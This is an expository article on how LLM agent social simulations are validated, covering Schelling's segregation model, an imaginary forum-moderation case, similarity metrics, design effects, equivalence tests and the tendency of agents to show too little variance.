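# Validating LLM agent simulations: the limits of statistical metrics and the use of human judgement

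## LLM agent simulations and what it means to validate one

An LLM agent simulation is a computer model of a group of people in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, decides what each simulated person says and does. Researchers use these simulations to study how false news spreads, how people bargain or shop, and what might happen if a government or a website changed its rules. Part of their appeal is that they need no recruits and put nobody at risk. The literature is growing fast. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026), a study of how to design such simulations, reports that a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 returned 4,200 results for that year alone.

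Validating a simulation means checking whether the simulated people behave as real people would. Researchers disagree about how to do this. Some compare simulated behaviour statistically with records of what real people did, and others ask people to judge it. The idea of validation is much older than language models.

### From fixed rules to language models

LLM agent simulations developed from the agent-based model (ABM), a computer model in which many individual agents act and interact, producing group patterns. The best-known example, from the economist Thomas Schelling's *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), is simple enough to run by hand. Schelling placed 138 counters of two kinds at random on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, leaving about a third of the squares empty. Each counter represented a resident, whose neighbourhood was the eight surrounding squares. A resident was content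 if at least half of the neighbours were of the same kind. Discontented residents moved in turn to the nearest empty square where that condition held, followed by any whom those moves had made discontented, until every resident was content.

At the start, residents had about as many neighbours of the other kind as of their own. At the end, more than four-fifths of the average resident's neighbours were of the resident's own kind, and 54 of the 138 residents had no neighbour of the other kind, up from 13. No resident had asked for more than half of their neighbours to be of their own kind. When Schelling lowered the demand to about a third, segregation was slight. He also tried a version in which residents wanted three neighbours of their own kind and did not mind how many of the other kind lived nearby. The board ended up about as segregated as in the original version. He concluded that one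 usually cannot infer individual motives from a group pattern, which is a warning against validating a model by its group patterns alone.

Schelling's model is deliberately crude. It leaves out organised discrimination and income differences, both of which he was willing to rank as more important than individual choice. But his whole theory of behaviour fits in one sentence, and anyone who doubts that theory can change it, move the counters again and see what difference it makes.

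In an LLM agent simulation, a language model decides what the agents do. Each agent has a persona, which describes the person the model is to play, including their age, job, temperament and opinions. Many agents also have a memory and a way of making plans. Most later work follows the design of *Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023), which populated a small virtual town with such agents. Its program records everything an agent experiences. When the agent has to act, the program selects the relevant records and puts them into the prompt, the text given to the language model, which then writes what the agent does next. The program also has the model draw general conclusions from the records now and then, and stores these as further memories.

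Agents of this kind are clearly more realistic, because they can argue, joke and change the subject, but nobody can read the rule they follow any more. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) explains that, unlike in classical models, the decision mechanism sits in the opaque weights of the language model (the billions of numbers fixed in training), and researchers steer it with prompts written in ordinary language. Adornetto and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Agents in Agent-Based Modeling*, recommend hybrids of the two kinds of model.

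### A forum of one hundred agents

In an imaginary case, the operator of an online discussion forum is considering a moderation rule: a member who posts something abusive receives a warning, and after a third abusive post cannot post for a week. Before imposing the rule on real members, the operator asks a researcher to try it on 100 agents. Each agent has a persona modelled on the forum's membership and remembers the threads it has taken part in. The agents post and reply for thirty simulated days, and the researcher executes the simulation several times with the rule and several times without it. Each complete execution is a run. In the runs with the rule, abuse is a fifth lower and few agents stop participating. The operator then has to decide whether to adopt the rule.

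*Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti, 2025) describes something close to this, a simulator named COSMOS in which agents with demographic and personality profiles post and comment on contentious topics. Each run produces two parallel conversations that differ only in moderation, and an automatic detector scores every message for toxicity. The strictest ban removed about half of the total toxicity, but it also removed 45 per cent of all posts and comments, some of them harmless. Personalised warnings written by a language model, with the tone left to the model, lowered toxicity by 8 to 11 per cent in four of the five runs and had no effect in the other.

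How toxic the agents were depended heavily on the prompt. Fidone and colleagues tried three versions. The first did not mention toxic language, the second expressly allowed it, and the third told the model to fit the level of toxicity to the persona and the situation. They compared the toxicity of the agents' messages with that of real comments from Reddit, a large discussion site, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The divergence was 1.37 for the first prompt, 0.57 for the second and 0.07 for the third. The wording of the prompt acted as a parameter, like the threshold of one half in Schelling's model, but no one could have worked out the size of its effect beforehand.

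### Verification, validation and operational validity

The standard terms come from engineering and operations research, where people had to decide whether to trust simulations of factories and queues. Sargent (2013), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, distinguishes verification from validation. Verification is making sure that the computer program is correct. In the forum, this means checking that the software counts abusive posts properly and suspends an agent after the third. Validation is a separate task because a correct program can still be a bad model of people. It means showing that the model is accurate enough for its intended use within the domain where it is meant to apply.

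Sargent calls the part of validation that examines a model's output operational validity. A model has it if its output is accurate enough for its purpose across the conditions in which someone intends to use it. A simulated forum therefore doesn't need to resemble the real one in every respect. It might be good enough to show whether warnings reduce abuse but useless for forecasting how many members will join next year. Sargent recommends that builders decide what accuracy they need before they start, or very soon after, and notes that a model may be valid under some conditions and invalid under others.

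Sargent also recommends checking whether the theories and assumptions behind a model are sound. For Schelling's board, we can read the rule and ask whether people behave that way. It is hard to see how to do the same for the forum, because the agents don't follow a written theory of why a person answers an insult with an insult. Validation therefore has to rely more on the output. Some researchers are nevertheless adapting the older methods. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) applies Sargent's framework to a simulation with LLM actors and adds checks of the actors' coherence, but it calls the methods for validating such simulations nascent.

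*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of operational validation. It simulates the technology section of Voat, a site modelled on Reddit, and compares thirty independent thirty-day runs with thirty separate thirty-day stretches of the real section's history. The numbers of users, new threads and daily active members agreed, in that their 99 per cent confidence intervals (the ranges of values compatible with the data) overlapped. But the simulation had too many comments, its threads were too long and its average toxicity was too high. The agents' opening posts were much more toxic than real ones, and their comments were less toxic. The model may be valid for studying how busy a small forum gets. For the operator's moderation rule, the misplaced toxicity would be a serious fault, because warnings would go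 mostly to people who start threads, when in the real forum they would go more often to people who reply.

Researchers sort validation methods by two distinctions, which Larooij and Törnberg explain in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025). External validation relies on something outside the model, such as records of real behaviour or the opinion of people who know the subject, while internal validation examines the model's own coherence and stability. Subjective validation relies on someone's assessment, and objective validation on a statistical comparison. The two distinctions can be combined. An earlier version of the review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), gives human judges as an example of an external, subjective method, and sensitivity analysis (changing a setting and measuring how far the results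 move) as an example of an internal, objective one.

Sargent uses "subjective" to describe how people reach a decision, and holds that they can use most validation techniques either subjectively or objectively. One technique he lists is the Turing test, in which people who know the real system try to tell its output from the model's, and he points to statistical procedures for analysing their answers. Such a test produces a statistical result from human judgements, so a validation that uses human judges can still be quantitative and rigorous, though critics of current practice sometimes write as if it could not.

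### How researchers validate LLM agent simulations

Larooij and Törnberg's review in *Artificial Intelligence Review* is the fullest survey of how researchers validate LLM agent simulations. They searched a bibliographic database in March 2025, found 209 papers, and checked the references of those that qualified. They kept only studies in which several LLM agents influence one another and the aim is to reproduce human social behaviour. This excluded work on agents that answer questions in isolation, including agents built from interviews with particular people. They found five kinds of validation in the 35 papers that remained.

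| Kind of validation | What researchers do | Papers using it as a main method | Papers using it in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or human-like judgement | Ask experts, paid online workers, themselves or another LLM to rate the behaviour | 12 | 2 |
| Well-known social patterns | Point to a resemblance with familiar findings, such as echo chambers | 14 | 6 |
| Similar models | Compare the results with those of an earlier simulation | 2 | 5 |
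| Human-generated data | Compare the results with real posts, purchases or experiments | 12 | 4 |
| Internal consistency | Vary prompts or settings and see whether the results hold | 1 | 3 |

The main methods add up to more than 35 because some papers have more than one. Fifteen papers relied on subjective assessment alone, and 22 used it as their primary method. About half had some external and objective check. Larooij and Törnberg consider this progress over older agent-based models, whose builders often argued only informally that the results were plausible.

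These figures are weaker evidence against human judgement than people often take them to be. In the review, "subjective" covers an expert comparing an agent's military decisions with a country's record, an author remarking that the agents seemed to conform, and a language model rating another model's text. The largest group in the table, comparison with familiar patterns, need not involve any outside judge. The review therefore shows that much validation is loose, but not how well careful human evaluation works, because it does not separate the careful studies from the rest. A single coder also sorted the studies, so agreement between coders could not be measured. Larooij and Törnberg concede this but think it matters less for classifying methods than for interpreting ambiguous material. Some cases are still borderline. For example, under familiar patterns they discuss a study that measured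 whether a simulated network had the very uneven spread of connections typical of social media, which is a quantitative test. Another coder might well move one or two papers, though hardly enough to change the general picture.

Larooij and Törnberg judge whether a validation is adequate by three minimal criteria. Purpose alignment means that researchers test the mechanism or outcome the model is supposed to inform. External grounding means that the evidence comes from human-generated data or from experimental benchmarks fixed in advance, not just from an impression of plausibility. Robustness means that researchers run the simulation multiple times and, where feasible, check how sensitive the results are to the main settings.

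COSMOS illustrates all three. It has external grounding, since Fidone and colleagues compared their agents with real Reddit users and found, for instance, that less agreeable personalities were more toxic in both groups (the correlation between agreeableness and toxicity was −0.18 among the real users and −0.32 among the agents). It has some robustness because they ran the simulation five times. Tailored warnings achieved nothing in one of those runs, so a single run could have been misleading. It falls short on purpose alignment, because the simulator is meant to predict how people respond to moderation, but the comparison with Reddit concerned toxicity without moderation. Fidone and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that human assessment, in cooperation with psychologists or sociologists, would help to fill it.

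Robustness was a widespread failing in the review, where most of the studies reported a single run. Money is one reason. Larooij and Törnberg price a simulation of 100 agents, the size of the imaginary forum, with ten interactions per agent at each of 100 steps. At prices of June 2025 a run cost about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with a more capable one. Trying ten values for each of two settings, ten times over, takes 1,000 runs, hence $5,000 or $100,000. (They give half a million for the second figure, but their own prices multiply to the lower sum.)

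### Why language models make validation harder

Agent-based models were already difficult to validate before language models arrived. Their builders could adjust so many assumptions that a model might fit almost any data, and other researchers could rarely reproduce the results. Larooij and Törnberg think that the properties of language models may well make these problems worse.

One is opacity. It is virtually impossible to say why a prompt produces a given reply, and the same prompt can produce different replies. If abuse declines in the simulated forum, the researcher cannot trace the decline to a rule the way Schelling could.

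Another difficulty is that the agents may misrepresent the people they stand for. LLM text tends to be politer, wordier and more eloquent than human writing, and a model playing a member of a social group often relies on stereotypes. A further difficulty is that a model trained on the research literature may simply reproduce its findings.

A language model also has no internal means of checking its output, so an agent may report remembering an event that never happened to it. Larooij and Törnberg expect this problem to be worst in situations unlike anything in the training data. But researchers often want to simulate something without precedent, such as the effects of a moderation rule that no forum has tried.

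Validation is still possible despite these problems, as Larooij and Törnberg say, but neither of the two ways modellers established trust in older models works well for LLM simulations. Some matched their models to detailed data, which is difficult when nobody can adjust the agents' behaviour directly. Others, like Schelling, kept the model so simple that people could see how it worked, and a simulation that runs on a language model is never simple in that sense.

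### Two views of human judgement

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from this situation. Some conclude that human judgement is necessary wherever statistical comparison gives no answer. In Sargent's older account, experts have to decide whether a model's output is reasonable when nobody can collect data on the real system. Social simulations often lack such data, and Li and Tao (2026) observe in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that a record of what really happened is rarely available for collective outcomes. The operator of the forum has no data on how members respond to a rule that is not yet in force. Former moderators could still read the simulated threads and say whether members behave like that when they receive a warning, and members could say whether the agents modelled on them respond as they would. Human-centred evaluation is a convenient term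 for such practices, in which the evidence is the judgement of people who read, question, work with or are represented by the agents.

The opposing view is that human judgement is a weak way to validate simulations and that better measurement should replace it. Li and Tao are closer to this side, despite their points about missing records. They warn that human-like transcripts create an illusion of validity, because an agent can stay in character while making its decisions in the wrong way. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) counts human ratings of plausibility and aggregate statistics among the surface-level techniques that miss how individuals behave, and tests agents against real users' comments. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) argues that a simulation used for purposes such as judging a policy must reproduce real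 patterns of behaviour as well as look plausible. *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, calls for shared benchmarks, open data and reproducible protocols before anyone relies on these simulations where the stakes are high. On this view, the operator should try the warnings on a small part of the real forum, measure what happens, and trust the agents only to the extent that they predicted it.

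## What a statistical test needs, and why open-ended behaviour does not supply it

Researchers who distrust human judges want to replace them with measurement, which usually ends in a statistical test. A poll shows what such a test needs. Suppose that exactly half of a town's voters backed a new bridge in last year's referendum. This year a pollster asks 1,000 randomly chosen voters the same question, and 520 say yes. To test whether opinion has changed, the pollster divides the gap of 2 percentage points by its standard error, the typical size of a chance error in a sample of that size, here 1.58 points. The result, z, is 1.26. If opinion had not changed, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five. This probability is the p-value, and researchers conventionally call a result significant only when it is below one in twenty (z beyond 1.96). The pollster therefore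 has no good evidence of a change.

The calculation works because the poll meets four conditions. The pollster has a defined quantity, the share of voters who say yes. The pollster also has reference data on that quantity from the same conditions, since the same town voted on the same question in the referendum. The units are independent, because no voter's answer influenced another's. Finally, a larger sample carries more information about the world, because the pollster learns a little more about the town from each extra voter.

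One argument against validating LLM agent simulations statistically is that open-ended behaviour meets none of these conditions, so a conventional test cannot validate it. The argument is weaker for some conditions than for others, because researchers have ways to restore several of them.

### A defined quantity

A statistical test compares numbers, but agents on a forum produce text. One way to turn that text into numbers is to score its similarity to real text. The older scores count shared words. *Bleu* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) introduced BLEU for machine translation, which is essentially the proportion of the machine's words and short phrases that also occur in a human translation. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004), written for automatic summaries, instead measures how much of the human text reappears in the machine's.

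Suppose someone on the forum proposes a meet-up, and a real member replies "I won't be there". One agent modelled on that member writes "I'll be there", and another writes "Sorry, can't make it". The first agent gives the opposite answer, yet two of its three words occur in the real reply. The second gives the right answer but scores zero on word overlap. Writing out the contractions raises the first agent's score further, because every word of "I will be there" occurs in "I will not be there".

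Lin gave a similar example. "Police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" score equally against "police killed the gunman" on a metric that counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, because each shares only the pair "the gunman". To address this, Lin proposed a version of ROUGE that rewards words for appearing in the same order. It gives the first sentence 0.75 and the second 0.5, even though the second reverses who killed whom.

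Such scores make sense for summaries and translations, where a source text determines what a good answer contains. Even there, Lin relied on human judgement to justify ROUGE, checking how well its scores correlated with the marks people had given the same summaries. No source text determines what a forum member will say next. Li and Tao call these scores a coarse proxy for open-ended social behaviour, but note that researchers still use them for agents that play characters.

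Newer scores try to capture meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the usual score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Texts on similar subjects have vectors that point in similar directions, so two refusals can score as similar even if they share no words. But a refusal and an acceptance can also score as similar, because they are on the same subject. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), the similarity these models measure reflects mainly topic and leaves out negation, so that "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" count as similar. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about grants and a barely reworded version of it had a similarity of 0.96, which rose to 0.98 when one of the two was negated.

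*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examined a safety check that compares an instruction with a rewritten version and raises an alarm if their similarity falls below 0.60. The check missed all 56 rewrites that broke the meaning, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. Frias attributes this to the way people write, since reversing a statement takes only a word or two, while paraphrasing it replaces nearly all the words. In Frias's examples, a reversed sentence and its original shared about 72 per cent of their combined vocabulary, while a faithful paraphrase and its original shared about 6 per cent.

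Some embeddings can often tell yes from no. When Frias compared reversals and rewordings that overlapped equally with the original, the two best of nine model configurations ranked the rewording as more similar to the original 79 to 90 per cent of the time. His test sets were small, with ten pairs of each type, and the best cut-off score depended on how many words the two texts shared, which a user would not normally know. Later models may do better, but for now a similarity score is a poor way to judge whether an agent did what the person would have done.

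A more dependable fix is to sort the text into categories instead of scoring similarity. Coders, who may be people or a program, mark each reply to the invitation as "coming", "not coming" or "no clear answer". The share of refusals is then as well defined as the share of yes votes in a poll, and "Sorry, can't make it" counts the same as "I won't be there". Tomašević and colleagues did something similar when they used a classifier to give each post and comment on their simulated Voat a probability of being toxic, and found that the toxicity was in the wrong place. Their embedding comparison did not reveal this, and matched 99.6 per cent of the simulated topics to a real counterpart.

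Coding leaves anything that no category covers, such as a joke or a change of mood, out of the comparison. Coders also make mistakes, which may differ between conditions. If the forum's agents respond to the moderation rule by switching from insults to sarcasm, and the program misses sarcasm, abuse will seem to fall when it has only changed its form. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, recommend checking how coding errors affect the difference between conditions, because a high overall rate of agreement between coders can hide this effect. With that precaution, coding supplies the defined quantity but not the other three conditions for a test, and somebody still has to judge what the categories should be.

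### Reference data from the same conditions

There are no reference data for an untried measure such as the forum's moderation rule. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) observe in *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* that the predicted effects of a policy simulation are hard to check because large-scale real-world verification is expensive and difficult to organise.

One response is to claim less for a simulation's results. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* simulates the companies that build AI models, along with their customers, funders and regulators, to see what happens if the designers of AI tests keep some of their questions secret. Experimental data on the effects of such choices are often lacking, so the paper presents its results as hypotheses for others to investigate, and explicitly not as predictions. This is a sensible use of a simulation, but predictions are what the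 operator of the forum most needs.

The more common response is what *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls "validate-then-simulate". Researchers show that the simulation agrees with human data where these exist, then rely on it where they don't. The operator might show, for instance, that the agents reproduce members' reactions to an earlier ban on advertising links. A test can establish that agreement, but the operator must still assume that it carries over from advertising to abuse. That assumption is least secure in novel situations, where Larooij and Törnberg expect language models to perform worst.

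Waiting for the event doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the event happens only once. Imagine that the operator adopts the rule and abuse falls by 5 per cent in the first month. In thirty simulated runs of that month, the change ranged from a fall of 35 per cent to a rise of 5 per cent, with an average fall of 20. It is unclear whether the simulation was wrong, because a single real month does not show how much the real outcome could have varied. Perhaps the rule would usually have brought a larger fall, but an unrelated quarrel kept abuse high that month.

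The researcher can check that the real outcome lies within the simulated range, as it does here, but this check favours simulations with a wide range. A simulation whose runs ranged from a fall of 80 per cent to a rise of 60 per cent would pass with almost any real outcome. A single observation can reveal that a simulation's range is too narrow or in the wrong place, but it cannot show that the simulated spread is right.

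The thirty stretches of real Voat history that Tomašević and colleagues used partly solve this problem, because they show how much real months vary. For the number of new threads, the confidence interval was 577 to 610 in the simulation and 495 to 642 on the real site. Each interval comes from thirty observations, so the difference in width means that real months varied more than four times as much as simulated ones. Although the intervals overlap, the simulated months were much too alike, which a comparison with a single real month could not have shown.

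The stretches are still parts of one history, in which members, feuds and habits persist from one month to the next. We therefore learn less from thirty months of one forum than we would from one month of each of thirty forums. The method also requires a long record under the conditions of interest, and no such record exists for a new rule.

### Independent units

Voters in a poll answer separately, but agents on a forum read and reply to one another's posts. An early quarrel in one run may turn many of its 100 agents abusive, so counting them as 100 independent observations would overstate the evidence.

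Statisticians describe this with the within-run correlation, written ρ. It is 0 when two agents in the same run are no more alike than two agents in different runs, and 1 when all the agents in a run behave identically. With *m* agents in each run, the design effect is

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

and dividing the number of agents by it gives the number of independent agents that would be equally informative. Take 10 runs of 100 agents with a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the 1,000 agents count as about 92. For a share near one half, the margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to about 10.

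Adding agents to each run barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent agents cannot exceed the number of runs divided by the correlation, a limit of 100 here. Ten runs of 10,000 agents each would still be equivalent to just under 100 independent agents, whereas doubling the number of runs without changing their size would raise the figure from 92 to about 183. A simulation with a huge population may therefore provide very little statistical evidence.

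The size of the correlation in practice has to be measured. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, studied groups of eight copies of one model, identical except that each had a private brief favouring one way of dividing a budget. In some runs the copies discussed the budget for thirty rounds, and in others they did not talk. Each copy answered a ten-item personality questionnaire, unrelated to budgets, before and after the run. In both scenarios that Zheng and colleagues tried, the answers changed by about 0.18 points more per personality trait when the copies had talked.

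This drift is weaker evidence of dependence than the paper's title suggests. Copies that spent the same number of rounds writing alone also drifted, and the difference between them and the copies that talked could be due to chance. Agents can also change during a run without becoming more alike. The direct evidence is the within-run correlation, which ranged from −0.079 to 0.129 across four sets of runs. A negative value means that agents in the same run differed from one another more than expected by chance. At a correlation of 0.129, the design effect was 1.91 for eight agents and would be nearly 14 for 100. A correlation of 0.1 is therefore realistic, but so is zero, and researchers have to estimate it for each simulation.

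Researchers can also avoid the problem by analysing runs instead of agents. They reduce each run to a single number, such as the share of abusive posts, and treat the runs as the sample. Ten runs with the rule and ten without then yield twenty observations, and it no longer matters how strongly the agents within a run influence one another. Zheng and colleagues recommend this, and *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) also advises researchers to plan their sample size around independent units such as runs.

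This method requires many runs. Suppose researchers have three runs with the rule and three without. There are only twenty ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, and an exact test calculates the share of those divisions that would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. Its two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.10, so even a very large effect of the rule could not be significant at the 0.05 level. A study with a single run, like most of those in Larooij and Törnberg's review, cannot use the method at all.

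*Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful statistical comparison. In Schelling's segregation model, the researchers used a language model to count similar neighbours for one of roughly 320 agents. They asked for a confidence interval no wider than 0.1 for the share of contented agents, and their software determined that this required twenty independent runs. Those runs took two seconds for the original model and almost two and a half hours for the version with the language model. Step-by-step tests found no significant difference, and the researchers concluded that the dynamics were the same. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because tests can miss a real difference, and intervals of that width leave room for one of several percentage points.

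Runs can also depend on one another. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) tests every combination of three models, four topics and three random seeds, which determine such things as the agents' initial opinions. It warns that the 36 combinations are not independent replications, because those with the same seed share a population. New seeds and personas for each run would fix this, but treating each run as one observation would still give independent data only for conclusions about the simulator, not about people. Runs that use the same language model all share any mistake it makes about people.

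### A sample size that carries information

The pollster's sample is limited by effort and money, and the pollster learns more about the town from each new voter. In a simulation, the researcher can choose a sample size almost as large as the computing budget allows.

If the voters in the bridge example are replaced with agents who decide independently, and 52 per cent of 1,000 agents say yes, the test against the referendum's 50 per cent gives z = 1.26, as before. The researcher may then report that the simulation does not differ significantly from reality. With 100,000 agents and the same 52 per cent, the standard error is ten times smaller, so z is 12.6 and the difference is highly significant. The simulation misses by 2 points in both cases, and the extra 99,000 agents add no information about the town. A researcher who hopes for agreement can therefore get a non-significant difference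 by using fewer agents.

Ecologists met this problem before LLM agents existed. White, Rassweiler and colleagues object to using significance tests to compare versions of a simulation (*Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, *Oikos*, 2014). Their main example is a rocky reef model that its builders ran 8,000 times to see whether it mattered which of three feeding rules the lobsters followed. The p-value was tiny, but the builders acknowledged that this was because of the sample size. They looked at the results by eye and decided that the feeding rule made little difference. White and colleagues think they were right to ignore the p-value, but should have decided beforehand how large a difference would matter and then measured the difference.

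White and colleagues also object that such a test is uninformative, because a programmer who has written different rules already knows that the results will differ. This objection has less force for LLM agents. A new prompt will almost certainly change their behaviour, but no one can tell in advance whether the change will be negligible, as the COSMOS run in which tailored warnings achieved nothing shows.

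Their argument concerns comparisons within a simulation, such as the forum with and without the rule. They accept that statistics have a place in comparing simulated output with observed data, though they call the standard tests perilous there too. Comparisons with observed data differ in that the human figure usually has its own sampling error. The referendum result was exact, but if the 50 per cent had come from a poll of 1,000 voters, uncertainty about the voters would have kept z from exceeding 1.26, however many agents were simulated.

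An equivalence test deals with the sample-size problem more directly. The researcher first fixes a margin, say 5 percentage points, within which the simulation would be good enough for its purpose. The test then starts from the assumption that the simulation is off by at least that much, and the data have to overturn it. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) sets out the usual procedure for comparing a simulated effect with a human one. It consists of two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the simulated figure is too low by the margin or more, and the other to rule out that it is too high by the margin or more. Both have to succeed. At the customary 5 per cent level this amounts to a simple rule:

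size of the gap + 1.645 × standard error of the gap < margin

For 100,000 agents and a poll of 1,000 voters, the left-hand side is 2 + 1.645 × 1.59, or about 4.6 points, and the simulation passes. With 100 agents it is about 10.6 points, and the simulation fails. The researcher no longer benefits from stopping early, and using more computing time no longer turns a trivial gap into a failure.

The result then depends on the margin. Sargent's advice to set the required accuracy at the outset is especially important here, because anyone who sees the results first can choose a margin that gives the conclusion they want. Sometimes the data provide a natural margin. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which examines whether a language model can replace one of several people coding texts, derives the margin from how much the human coders differ among themselves.

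Equivalence tests also need precise human data. If the poll had reached only 200 voters, its own uncertainty would put the left-hand side at 5.8 points even for a perfect simulation, so no simulation could pass. Shao and colleagues call this limit the precision floor, and adding more agents does not lower it. For an experiment with two equal groups, they calculate that a margin of 0.20 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary) requires about 136 people in each group, and a margin of 0.10 requires about 540.

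Shao and colleagues also found that passing an equivalence test may mean very little. They reanalysed an archive of 70 American survey experiments whose results GPT-4 had predicted. Across 156 comparisons, the predicted and observed effects had a correlation of 0.81. With a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, GPT-4 passed the test on 58 comparisons, while a baseline that always predicted no effect passed on 72 because many of the real effects were small.

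GPT-4 passed on 58 comparisons, but the fixed prediction of "no effect" also passed on 42 of them, so those 42 cannot show whether GPT-4 responded to the experiments. The other 16 show that it did, because a simulation that ignored the experimental treatment but had as much random error as GPT-4 would pass where "no effect" failed only 1.58 times on average. The total number of passes does not show this. The evidence also depends on the margin being fixed in advance. If the researcher could choose a margin for each comparison after seeing the predictions, the simulation that ignored the treatment would beat "no effect" on about 49 comparisons.

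In a second study, Shao and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 the materials of two experiments that told people how many others cared about climate change. The model passed three of four equivalence tests on what people intended to do, but a prediction of no effect would have passed the same three. The information was meant to change people's beliefs about what others think. The model's average shift on those beliefs was 0.065 standard deviations, compared with 0.351 for humans. Shao and colleagues recommend that researchers report, next to every equivalence result, whether a prediction of no effect would have passed.

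This recommendation is easy to follow because it requires only the human result. An equivalence test with that safeguard meets the sample-size condition if coding has defined the quantity and the standard error comes from independent runs. Neither the test nor statistical calibration, which uses human data to correct simulated estimates, can make up for missing reference data.

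## How a simulation can match the statistics and still be wrong

Suppose the forum's operator has reference data from a year ago, when the forum banned advertising links, surveyed its members about the ban and kept a full record of what they did under it. The researcher imposes the same ban on the agents, gives them the same survey, and decides in advance how closely their figures must match the members'. After twenty runs of the simulation, the figures match within that margin.

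Few LLM agent simulations have evidence this good, but it can still mislead. Each figure is a summary, and a simulation can match it and still be wrong about how opinion was divided, which members held which opinion, or why they acted as they did. If the reference data come from published research, the result may also have been in the language model's training data.

### Averages that hide the spread

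One survey question asked forum members how fair the ban was, from 1 (very unfair) to 5 (very fair). Half of them answered 1 and half answered 5, while every agent answered 3. Both means are 3, so the simulation passes an equivalence test on the mean. But it doesn't reproduce the real forum's two hostile camps, so it might fail to predict a revolt against an even stricter rule.

The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, catches this. Picture each set of answers as heaps of earth along the scale. The distance is the least average distance the earth has to travel to turn one set of heaps into the other. Here every answer of 3 has to move two points, either down to 1 or up to 5, so the distance is 2. On an ordered scale it can also be calculated directly:

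Wasserstein distance = sum over *k* of |*F*(*k*) − *G*(*k*)|

where *F*(*k*) is the share of people who answered *k* or lower, and *G*(*k*) is the same share among the agents. In the example the two shares differ by 0.5 at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and by nothing at 5, which again gives 2.

The Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart two answers are. If everyone in the forum answers 4, agents who all answer 5 are at a distance of 1, and agents who all answer 1 are at a distance of 3. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Fidone and colleagues used to compare toxicity, would rate both failures as equally bad. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) prefers the Wasserstein distance for this reason. One of its examples is a ten-point question that reflected how religious people were. Middle-aged American men gave a wide range of answers, with 37 per cent choosing 10, but 90 per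 cent of the model's answers were 5.

The Wasserstein distance only works for answers that have an order. Members' reactions to a warning, coded as "apologises", "argues" or "leaves", have no such order. For such categories, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) recommends the total variation distance, which is the smallest share of the agents' answers that would have to change category to match the human distribution. Neither distance shows what kind of mistake the agents make. A Wasserstein distance of 0.3 might mean that their answers are too high or too low on average, or that they are too similar to each other. Researchers have to compare the means and standard deviations to find out which.

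LLM agents are often too much alike. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, reviewed 21 simulation studies from 2023 to 2025, of which 14 compared the agents with people. All 14 compared averages, but only nine checked variance, the standard measure of spread. Seven of those nine found less variance among the agents than among people, and the other two did not claim to match human variance. Wu and colleagues chose papers from leading AI conferences and papers with many citations, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

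*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviewed 52 papers that used language models as substitutes for human respondents and found that 35 had checked nothing beyond averages. It also compared the spread of model and human answers in four public datasets. In three of them, the standard deviation of the model's answers to a typical question was 63, 58 and 49 per cent of the human figure. In the fourth, an American election survey answered by GPT-3, a much older model than the others, it was 99 per cent. That exception rests on only four questions, but it shows that a loss of spread is not inevitable.

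Wu and colleagues argue that agents drift towards an "average persona", whatever personas their prompts describe, because of how language models learn. Training rewards a model for predicting likely text, which favours common opinions and common ways of putting them. In one of their examples, players choose a number and try to come closest to two-thirds of the average choice. GPT-4 chose the numbers most popular among people, 33, 50 and 66, but chose other numbers much less often than people did.

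How much this matters depends on what the simulation is for. Wu and colleagues point to the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold models, in which people join in with something once enough others have done so. In a forum of 100 members, the number of others who must join a quarrel before a member does might range from 0 to 99, with one member at each number. The member with a threshold of 0 starts the quarrel, the member with a threshold of 1 follows, and eventually all 100 are quarrelling. If 100 simulated agents instead all have a threshold of 49.5, their average matches the real one exactly, but no quarrel ever begins.

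Wu and colleagues accept qualitative conclusions about group patterns when a simulation gets the average right but the spread too small, though not conclusions about exact shares or the paths of individual agents. This is reasonable for some patterns. For example, they cite an LLM version of Schelling's model in which fairly uniform agents still produced segregation. Qualitative conclusions would not be safe for quarrels, and Wu and colleagues list tipping points among the subjects that require varied agents. Of the nine studies in their review that addressed such subjects, only four checked both the average and the variance.

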